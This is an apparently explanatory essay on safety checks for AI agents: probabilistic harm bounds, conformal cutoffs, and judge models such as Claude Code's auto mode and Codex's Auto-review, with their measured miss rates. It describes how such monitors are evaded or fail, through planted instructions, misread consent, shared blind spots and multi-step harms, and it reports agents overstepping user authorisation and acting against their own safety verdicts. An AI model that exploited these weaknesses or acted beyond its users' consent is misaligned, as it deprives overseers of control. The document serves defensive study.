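The weights are also hard to compute. The bandit problem had 1,024 theories, but a realistic description of a company's servers and staff would have far too many to list. One option is to train a neural network to estimate the weights quickly. Finding the plausible set is much harder, because it requires searching for unlikely theories that predict serious harm. The researchers hope that partial theories might be enough, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they take a risk.

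Most safety instructions are in ordinary language, and labelling enough examples of each by hand is impractical. Bengio has proposed training a model to treat a sentence such as "the deletion harmed a colleague" as an event with a probability, and to assign probabilities to the sentence's possible meanings. The bound would then depend on whether the right meaning is among those the model includes.

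A trained estimator also makes mistakes of its own, which the theorems do not cover and which an agent might learn to exploit.

An estimate can also mislead the agent that receives it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video, which drafted a formal dispute and asked a risk predictor about it. The predictor returned a score of zero, and the agent filed the dispute unchanged. The agent took the score as confirmation that the procedural conditions were satisfied, but a forecast of harm cannot show whether they were.

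### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025, is trying to build an estimator of this kind, which it calls Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Before training, software would rewrite most human text so that "X is true" becomes "someone claimed X". The predictor would then learn to explain why people write what they do, rather than to imitate them.

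LawZero also wants training never to reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. A predictor that learned to prefer certain outcomes could give low harm estimates for actions that led to those outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

The paper's guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it holds back. It blocks the action if acting would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a set amount or more. If deleting the branches raised the probability of harm from 1% to 4.2%, the odds would be multiplied by about 4.3 and the log-odds would rise by 1.47. A rise from 0.01% to 0.043% would count about the same. The comparison assumes that holding back is the cautious choice, which is false when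 a leaked password is online, because waiting leaves it exposed. The paper calls for a separate safe default in such cases.

This guardrail is more like the weighted average than the plausible set. In the branch example, its estimate would be about 0.042, so the paused-experiment theory would raise the estimate but could not block the action on its own. The threshold has to include a margin for the predictor's errors.

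The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training, the predictor's settings are random. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones that fit the training target about equally well. Training can multiply this share by at most C. The proof is short once such a C exists, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training does not reward those errors. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

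They illustrate R with a chatbot that would have to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The real figure could be far larger, since one failure to recognise a manipulative style of conversation might cause all 10,000 errors. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes or any hazard that the training data does not reveal.

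Small risks may also accumulate over many approvals. If 100 approved actions each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would be about 22,000 times higher. A one-in-a-million chance would become about 2%. According to the paper, developers must check or assume a limit for the whole series of actions, because a limit on each action doesn't limit the total.

LawZero has published more theory than measurement. The 2026 paper lists what the rewriting software must do but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of the design to future work. LawZero's research page describes an experiment in which existing language models easily noticed when researchers disturbed their internal activity, but the experiment does not measure how well Scientist AI would predict harm. The Canadian and German governments have since committed C$300 million, according to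 BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the first working products are due in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One answer is that companies already use such agents, and LawZero wants to attach its guardrail to those agents.

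### Conformal bounds

Conformal risk control limits the rate of harm without any theory of the world. Developers use labelled examples to choose a cutoff for a risk score, and the score can come from any model. *CORA* (2026) applies this to agents that operate phone apps. The agent may run an action on its own only if the score is at or below the cutoff. The developers collect n past actions, label each one harmful or harmless, and choose the highest cutoff for which

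(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

Here k is the number of harmful actions in the collection that would have run, and b is the harm budget. With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 examples, no cutoff meets that budget.

The guarantee is that the probability of the next proposed action being both harmful and allowed to run is at most b. This holds even if the risk scores are poor, although poor scores lower the cutoff and so block more harmless actions. The guarantee assumes that the next action and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. An attacker who studies the check, or an agent that changes its behaviour after a refusal, breaks this assumption. The Bayesian bound for changing data does not require exchangeability, but it does require the true theory to be on its list of theories.

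A budget of 1% can allow more harm than it seems to, because it is a share of all proposed actions. If the agent runs only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions that run may be harmful. If only 0.1% of proposals are dangerous, a check that allows everything misses every dangerous action and still stays within the budget.

An average error rate can also hide errors in the most important part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent paying an invoice, where text planted in an email might change the recipient. Suppose 1,000 fields across many tool calls include 10 payment recipients, and 5 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, but half the payments go to the wrong recipient. The paper therefore sets a separate error limit for each kind of field, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

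A judge model may give only a verdict, with no score to which a cutoff could be applied. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes using a statistical test on labelled examples to choose the judge's written instructions rather than a cutoff. The method aims to keep the risk below a limit with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the possible sets of examples. CORA's guarantee, by contrast, is an average over those sets, so an unlucky set can leave an agent above its risk budget.

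## Using a separate model to judge actions

A judge model reads the user's request and the proposed action and returns a verdict, much as an informed overseer would. Unlike a fixed rule, it can take account of what the user probably meant. It needs only instructions in ordinary language, whereas the statistical bounds need labelled examples or a list of theories. Someone still has to measure how often its verdicts are wrong.

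Anthropic released auto mode, which uses a judge model to check Claude Code's actions, in March 2026 and has described it in unusual detail. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November, which means many people now rely on its judge.

### How an action reaches the judge

Most actions in auto mode never reach the judge. A fixed allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, and users can add rules for commands they trust. Auto mode sets aside user rules that it recognises as too broad, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the judge. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers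 can review those edits through version control.

The judge model evaluates all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. At launch, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions contain a fixed procedure and three parts that users can edit. The first describes the trusted environment, which by default contains only the current repository (a project's stored code and its history). The second lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, and the third lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

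The command that deletes the old branches goes to the judge because it is a shell command. The judge should find that a block rule applies and no exception does, since the deletion may destroy shared work that the agent did not create. It then has to decide whether the user authorised the deletion. Under Anthropic's strict rule on consent, the request does not authorise it.

The judge works in up to two passes. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token (the unit of text a language model produces), with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input again, except that the final instruction is now to reason before answering. The system can reuse most of its computation from the first pass, and the judge reasons only about flagged actions.

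If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason instead of the command's output, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In the branch example, the agent could show the user the list of branches and ask which to delete.

Tests by Mou and colleagues support giving the agent the judge's reason instead of ending the run. They used their judge, TS-Guard, to protect a GPT-4o agent from planted instructions in the AgentDojo benchmark. About 1% of attacks succeeded with either approach, but the agent completed 42.8% of its ordinary tasks when it received feedback and 20.8% when the system ended the run. On another benchmark, a smaller agent carried out 7.0% of the attackers' tasks when it received the judge's full analysis and 26.0% when it received only a safety rating.

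### What the judge does not see

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the judge's input so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to make a bad decision. Even an honest agent could mislead the judge by confidently stating a mistaken belief, such as that the branches are abandoned.

The judge does not receive tool outputs either, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation". The judge never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it. A separate detector scans tool outputs and adds a warning for the agent when one looks like an attempt to redirect it.

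Anthropic found that adding the agent's explanations and the tool outputs to the judge's input made it worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. With the commands alone, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested because it could not see the user's messages, its main evidence of consent.

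Leaving out tool outputs also removes facts the judge needs. If the agent cancels a job called abc123, the judge cannot check whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case, the command `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. It removes only the build files in one of the paper's two projects, but removes the source code and its history in the other. A judge that sees only the command gets the same text in both cases.

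The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool had hidden destructive behaviour, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Six existing approval systems let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's judge, so the range is weak evidence of Anthropic's own error rate. Approvers that relied on the text also tended to block the harmless counterparts along with the dangerous tasks.

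The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox and shows a judge model what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and 1.0% of the harmless ones were blocked. The test suits Caper because the researchers built the tasks around effects that the command does not reveal. For the branch deletion, Caper would show only an attempt to contact the server, because its sandbox has no network access.

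### Errors in the two passes

Anthropic measured auto mode on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These are the vendor's figures, from its own data and labels. The second pass checks only the actions that the first pass flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch any that the first pass allowed. Of the flagged actions, it released about 95% of the harmless ones, but also about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data leaks. A team that cared mainly about avoiding misses could use the first pass alone, which would block about one harmless action in twelve.

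If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the full system would miss one or two of them and block about 40 harmless actions. It would raise about five false alarms for every dangerous action it caught, compared with roughly eighty at the rates TS-Guard achieved on AgentDojo. The test sets differ too much for an exact comparison, and the 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases.

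The two miss rates also measure different abilities. Sending passwords to an unknown server looks suspicious in almost any session, so a judge can often recognise it from the command. An overeager action is harder to recognise this way because it may be routine work that this user did not authorise.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge found something in the user's messages that looked like permission but did not check what it covered. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a shared project), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as permission for the new action.

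The judge model had the user's exact words and correct information about what a force-push does. Its verdict still depended on how specific permission must be to cover a possible loss, which in turn depends on how serious the loss would be and how much people mind being asked. A developer working alone may reasonably expect cleaning up a pull request to include a force-push, but the same words should not be enough permission if colleagues have built on the branch.

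Anthropic reports that it tried to fix the problem by changing the judge's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. A stricter reading of consent would presumably block more actions that users wanted.

Judge models do much better when permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places each of 50 operations in four contexts, two with valid permission and two without. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. A judge that ignores permission and gives an operation the same verdict in all four contexts is wrong in half of them. Three security experts were unanimous on 186 of the 200 contexts.

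Two of the eight judges tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, gave the right verdict on all 160 test cases. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. On another 1,215 requests, taken from public examples for access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, while Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Some judges can therefore apply written permissions almost perfectly, but users of coding agents rarely write out their permissions.

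A judge that relies on consent will also approve some dangerous actions because the user requested them. *Ajar* (2026) reports an outside test in which auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's own message asked for the call. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was instead in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the agent. Anthropic also describes "hard denies", mainly for sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which the judge should refuse even if the user asks. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For these actions, a fixed rule replaces the judgment about consent, although a model still has to recognise when the rule applies.

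### Red-teaming and later changes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then changed the judge, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

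Apollo tested the new version on those attacks and on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version's miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new version's would be about 8%.

The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. But the post gives no false-alarm rate for the changed judge, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from blocking more actions. Apollo's attacks were malicious by design, while the 52 overeager actions came from agents trying to help, so the 7% does not replace the earlier 17%. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

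Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence about the judge, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The test was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own judge in place. OpenAI released a new version of that judge shortly before Anthropic published these results.

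### Auto-review in Codex

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a judge called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and the judge reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

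OpenAI's judge receives more information than Anthropic's. Its documentation, *Auto-review*, lists user messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The judge can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does. In the branch example, it could read the list of branches, which Anthropic's judge never receives. The extra context may also expose it to an agent's mistaken account or an attacker's text. The two companies tested their judges on different actions, so their results do not show which approach is better.

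Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, revealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the judge. The miss rate therefore depends partly on a value judgment about which actions are serious enough to block.

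The judge also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.9% if all those approvals were correct, but the same post warns that users approve commands they do not fully understand. All these figures come from OpenAI.

According to OpenAI, the judge can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Users can also override a refusal. This avoids some of the confusion over consent because their approval covers only one retry of the exact action refused, not similar actions later. The judge receives the approval with the retry, but may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

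Trębacz and colleagues do not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Their own testers misled it, and it cannot stop harm that an agent causes inside the sandbox. They also warn that it does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

### Agreement with people

Error rates for one kind of danger may not carry over to another. Under Mou and colleagues' strict scoring, Qwen3Guard missed nearly every unsafe step in AgentDojo but only 15% in AgentHarm, a collection of harmful user requests. It missed 92% in ASB, which includes harmful tools and planted instructions. GPT-4o missed none in AgentDojo, 4% in AgentHarm and 40% in ASB. TS-Guard missed between 3% and 11% in all three, though it had been trained on other parts of ASB.

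*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared judge models with two expert annotators on a random sample of 100 complete runs by a GPT-4o agent. The annotators agreed with each other on 94% of the runs. Some runs, in the annotators' view, failed before any danger arose. Of the rest, the annotators called 90.4% unsafe, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, called 45.2% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent carried out a harmful request without saying it agreed to it. It also treated error messages as signs that a run had failed, even when the agent had gone on to reach the dangerous part.

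The same model agreed with people far more often when researchers gave it a specific standard for each task. In *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged whether agents that ordered food or booked travel had broken a particular written rule. Two human annotators checked each verdict, and fewer than 5% needed correction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same runs and disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 3.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93.

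A clear standard probably explains some of the improvement, but the two studies used different agents and tasks. The annotators in *Risky-Bench* also reviewed verdicts the model had already given, which can make people more likely to agree. And the judge was given the rule that the test was designed to make the agent break, whereas in everyday use a judge has to identify what might be wrong without that information.

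Some judges fail to give a usable answer. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, tested five judges on 5,219 records of agent runs. One version of DeepSeek V4 gave a valid result for only 58.8% of them. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, 117 to 124 of 160 cases had no readable decision. Their system blocked the operations in those cases, so an evaluator who counted only harmful actions stopped would have credited the model with caution when its output was unreadable. Forcing the model to use the correct format made every decision readable, though some were still wrong.

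Speed also limits what a live check can do. Wang and Gao tested four judges that wrote explanations, and the strongest, GLM-5.2, took a median of 33 seconds per record. JEV, a commercial model that returns only short answers, took about one second. Judging one action might be faster, since these were complete records. Still, the difference helps explain why auto mode starts with a one-token answer.

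### Why the agent does not judge itself

Trębacz and colleagues object to having an agent check its own actions because training optimises it to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A separate judge only has to decide whether the action should run, though using one adds the cost of a second model.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found another reason to use a separate model as the judge. They gave three open-weight models the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed tool call, and in the other, it chose among several calls. Sometimes a model correctly judged that a call should be blocked but still preferred that call when choosing.

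The models still had information about which calls were unsafe when they were choosing between them. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity while they were judging calls could predict which were unsafe from their activity while they were choosing. At the standard strength, altering that activity to push the verdict strongly towards "block" changed the preference between actions by at most 3.6% as much as an alteration aimed directly at the preference. The experiment scored preferences among a few tool calls in a simulation, so it does not show how often a deployed agent would ignore its own verdict.

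When a separate judge blocks an action, the surrounding software stops it, regardless of what the agent prefers or what the judge would have chosen in the agent's place.

### Whether checking is easier than acting

A judge can be simpler than the agent, or cheaper to run, if checking an action is easier than choosing one. Christiano has argued that checking is usually easier. For example, a mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found. John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, disagrees that this is true in general. People regularly buy products with serious defects because they do not know what to look for, and a judge may overlook a flaw in an agent's action for the same reason.

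Judging whether an action is safe can be harder than finding a safe action. An agent can easily find some safe action, such as reading a file, but the judge has to rule on whatever the agent proposes. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that stops, but the halting problem shows that no algorithm can determine whether every possible program will stop.

Auto mode's errors suggest that Christiano and Wentworth are each right about part of the task. Recognising a force-push takes much less skill than repairing the code, which supports Christiano. But judging whether the user wanted the force-push requires much the same understanding of the request that the agent needed, and the judge has less context, so Wentworth's doubts seem justified there.

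Companies may need automated checking even where it is difficult. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) proposes automated code review because AI systems are producing more code than people can examine thoroughly. However, theoretical work suggests that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the system it checks cannot be guaranteed to catch every harmful output.

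### Shared blind spots

In auto mode a Claude model judges Claude agents, and in Codex an OpenAI model judges an OpenAI agent. Models from the same developer may have similar training and so make similar mistakes. A related problem is that language models can favour outputs like their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists this as a weakness in its method, because it used Claude 5.5 models to classify code reviews written by other Claude 5.5 models.

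Mistakes shared by the agent and the judge matter because the judge evaluates only actions the agent has already chosen. Suppose a judge misses 2% of dangerous commands written by testers, but 40% of those an agent proposes because it has misread a request. If most dangerous proposals in real use come from misread requests, the judge's actual miss rate will be far higher than the 2% measured in testing.

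This may be one reason auto mode missed more of the real overeager actions than of the synthetic leaks. A Claude agent had already chosen each of the real actions as a way to help its user. But the two sets also contained different kinds of danger, and Anthropic's figures cannot separate these possible causes. Removing the agent's explanations stops the judge from copying its reasoning, but the judge may still make the same mistake independently. A judge from another developer might help if it makes different errors.

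### Harm in a sequence of actions

Even a judge that is right about each action on its own can allow a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent short of disk space reduces how long a server keeps backups from 30 days to one. Two days later, it deletes some old branches on the grounds that backups exist. Either action might be acceptable alone, but together they could permanently destroy a colleague's work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw individually safe steps lead to unsafe outcomes in their tests.

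Auto mode's judge does receive the agent's earlier commands, so it could notice the change to the backups. Judging is harder when the agent passes part of a job to a helper agent. In the helper's session, the main agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so the whole task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when the main agent hands over the work and again when the helper returns its results. The first check can block the handover, but the second only adds a warning.

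Long runs make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. It concluded that checks on individual actions are no longer enough to follow the intent of a run that may last days or weeks.

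The chance of a miss also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, and its errors were independent, it would have a 43% chance of missing at least one of three attempts. Errors on repeated attempts at the same goal are probably not independent, so the real figure could be much lower, but the calculation shows why both companies stop an agent after several refusals.

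Judging the whole run gives the model more to read, which may make it less accurate. Wang and Gao measured the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe runs a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. JEV's score fell from 85.2 on runs of five to eight steps to 57.5 on runs of more than sixteen, and GLM-5.2's fell from 78.5 to 50.6. Most of the records came from a collection about data moving between systems, which also had many of the longest runs. That collection's difficulty may therefore explain part of the decline.

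Wang and Gao's judges read each record after the run had ended, but a live monitor has to recognise a pattern while there is still time to intervene. In the backup example, the danger may become clear only when the agent proposes to delete the branches. The monitor can still block that deletion, but the older backups are already gone.

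## What a limited number of tests can show

The error rates reported for judge models come from finite sets of test cases, but a team that relies on a judge needs to know its error rate on future actions. Test results support a conclusion about future actions only if those actions resemble the tested ones. Even then, the results give only a range of possible error rates, which is often wide.

### No failures in n tests

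Suppose a coding agent takes n actions with its safety check switched on, and none causes harm. If each action independently has the same probability p of causing harm, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester wants to know the largest p that is compatible with this result. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the p for which

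(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or complications.

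After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million actions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

This bound applies to how often harm occurs with the agent and the check working together, so it may be a poor measure of the check alone. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check could have stopped all ten and still have a miss rate of up to 26%. If the team later gives the agent riskier work, more of its proposals will be dangerous and the old bound will no longer apply.

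Repeating a test also gives less evidence than running the same number of different tests. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on auto mode came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 were independent, the success rate of such attacks would be at most about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 720 runs would give only as much evidence as 72 tests, and the bound would be about 4%.

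*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using cautious bounds like this in later decisions. A team that enters 0.03% into a calculation of expected losses may reject a useful agent whose real failure rate is a hundredth of that. The paper recommends starting with an estimate based on everything already known, then updating it with the test results. For example, if the server blocks all delete commands from the agent's account, the team has a good reason to expect almost no deletions, whatever n is. For most other kinds of harm, teams don't have such a clear reason to expect a low rate.

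### Nine misses out of 52

When a test does produce failures, a small sample still leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates. Anthropic reported that auto mode's judge missed 17% of real overeager actions, which is about 9 of the 52 in the test. A standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

Narrowing that range to 15–19% would take about 1,350 cases, 26 times as many. These cases are slow to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice.

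The interval accounts only for chance in which cases turned up. The 52 cases came from actions that employees refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set excludes any action that looked harmless to everyone. If the judge tends to overlook the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate, and collecting more cases in the same way would not reveal this.

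Synthetic cases are much easier to produce. The judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, which gives an interval of about 4.4% to 7.3%. That interval is narrow, but it applies only to leaks like the generated ones and cannot make up for the lack of overeager actions to test.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Some systems need failure rates far below any in these examples. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

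In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, they put the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing at

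t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is 1/2. For an agent with 10,000 clean actions, the formula gives an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean, but only about a 1% chance that the next million will be. An observer who starts out confident in the program will get higher probabilities, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a test of 1,000 hours supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure beforehand.

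Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first. During tests of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so the earlier record without failures does not fully apply to the repaired program, and replacing an agent's language model is a much bigger change than most repairs.

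Testers can run thousands of copies of a software agent cheaply, unlike a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allowed for faster testing, and calculated that a system that receives one input a month in use but takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the same reliability target in 16 days. They warned, however, that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For an agent, someone would have to decide whether each of three million outcomes was harmful. If a judge model did this and missed half of the harmful outcomes, finding no harm in n tests would support a bound of only 6/n.

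*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also thought that testing could support modest reliability targets. For example, if a team would accept one mistaken deletion of a recoverable local branch in 1,000, about 3,000 representative tests without a failure would be enough.

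### Trying the action somewhere else

A sandbox trial avoids much of this statistical problem because it tests the proposed action itself. Running the branch deletion on an isolated copy of the Git server would show exactly which branches disappear.

Relying on the trial means assuming that the copy responds like the real system in every way that matters. The trial will not show that the action would erase a change a colleague uploads after the trial, or break a nightly job that nobody thought to copy. A script can also behave differently in the copy and the real system without any intent to deceive, for example because it checks the date or looks for a network connection.

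Many actions involve services that are expensive to copy, such as a bank or a hospital's records system. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls by writing plausible outputs for them. This let researchers test many situations without building any of the software, but it relies on the invented outputs resembling real ones. If the model lacks information about how a particular server handles a deletion, it may make up a reassuring output.

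Later test environments have used more real software. In OpenAgentSafety, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a real command line, file system and web browser inside a container, with local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Language models still played the colleagues and customers. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, and GPT-4o varied them to make 356. An agent probably handles variants of the same task in similar ways, so the 356 tasks provide less evidence than 356 independent tests would.

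Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the tasks ended before anything dangerous could happen, usually because the agent could not log in, find its way around a website or use a tool correctly. In the remaining tasks, a judge model rated the behaviour unsafe in 49% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini, both 2025 models. A tester who counted the early failures as safe would have reported an unsafe rate of only 41% for o3-mini. A low rate of harm may therefore only mean that the agent often failed early, and a more capable agent would reach the dangerous part more often.

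The result also depended on how the researchers looked for harm. A program that inspected the final state of the files and websites found unsafe outcomes in only 32% of o3-mini's remaining tasks, partly because a failed attempt leaves no damage. But the program also found damage that the judge model missed. With Claude Sonnet 4, this happened in 15% of tasks.

### Attacks, gradual release and extrapolation

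In adversarial testing, people or AI systems try to make the check fail. They find faults much faster than random tests do, but because they choose their cases, their success rate does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Finding nothing is reassuring only if we assume that future attackers will be no more inventive than the testers.

Stress tests support stronger claims about a bridge than about software, because a bridge that holds 50 tonnes will normally hold 40. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails on particular combinations of events, so surviving a hard case does not guarantee success on an easier one. They therefore considered stress testing mainly a way to find bugs. Similarly, an AI agent may resist an elaborate planted instruction and still misread a simple request to clean up old branches.

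Companies can also release an agent gradually, first to a few users and then to more. This tests the agent on real work, but it assumes that the early users resemble the later ones and that people will notice early failures while the damage is still small. The number of actions completed without a failure limits how fast the release can grow. After n such actions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n by the rule of three, so a next stage of 10n actions could bring as many as 30 failures. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives such a stage only a 9% chance of having no failures, compared with 50% for a stage of n actions.

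A system can fail badly even after a long record of reliable real-world use. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

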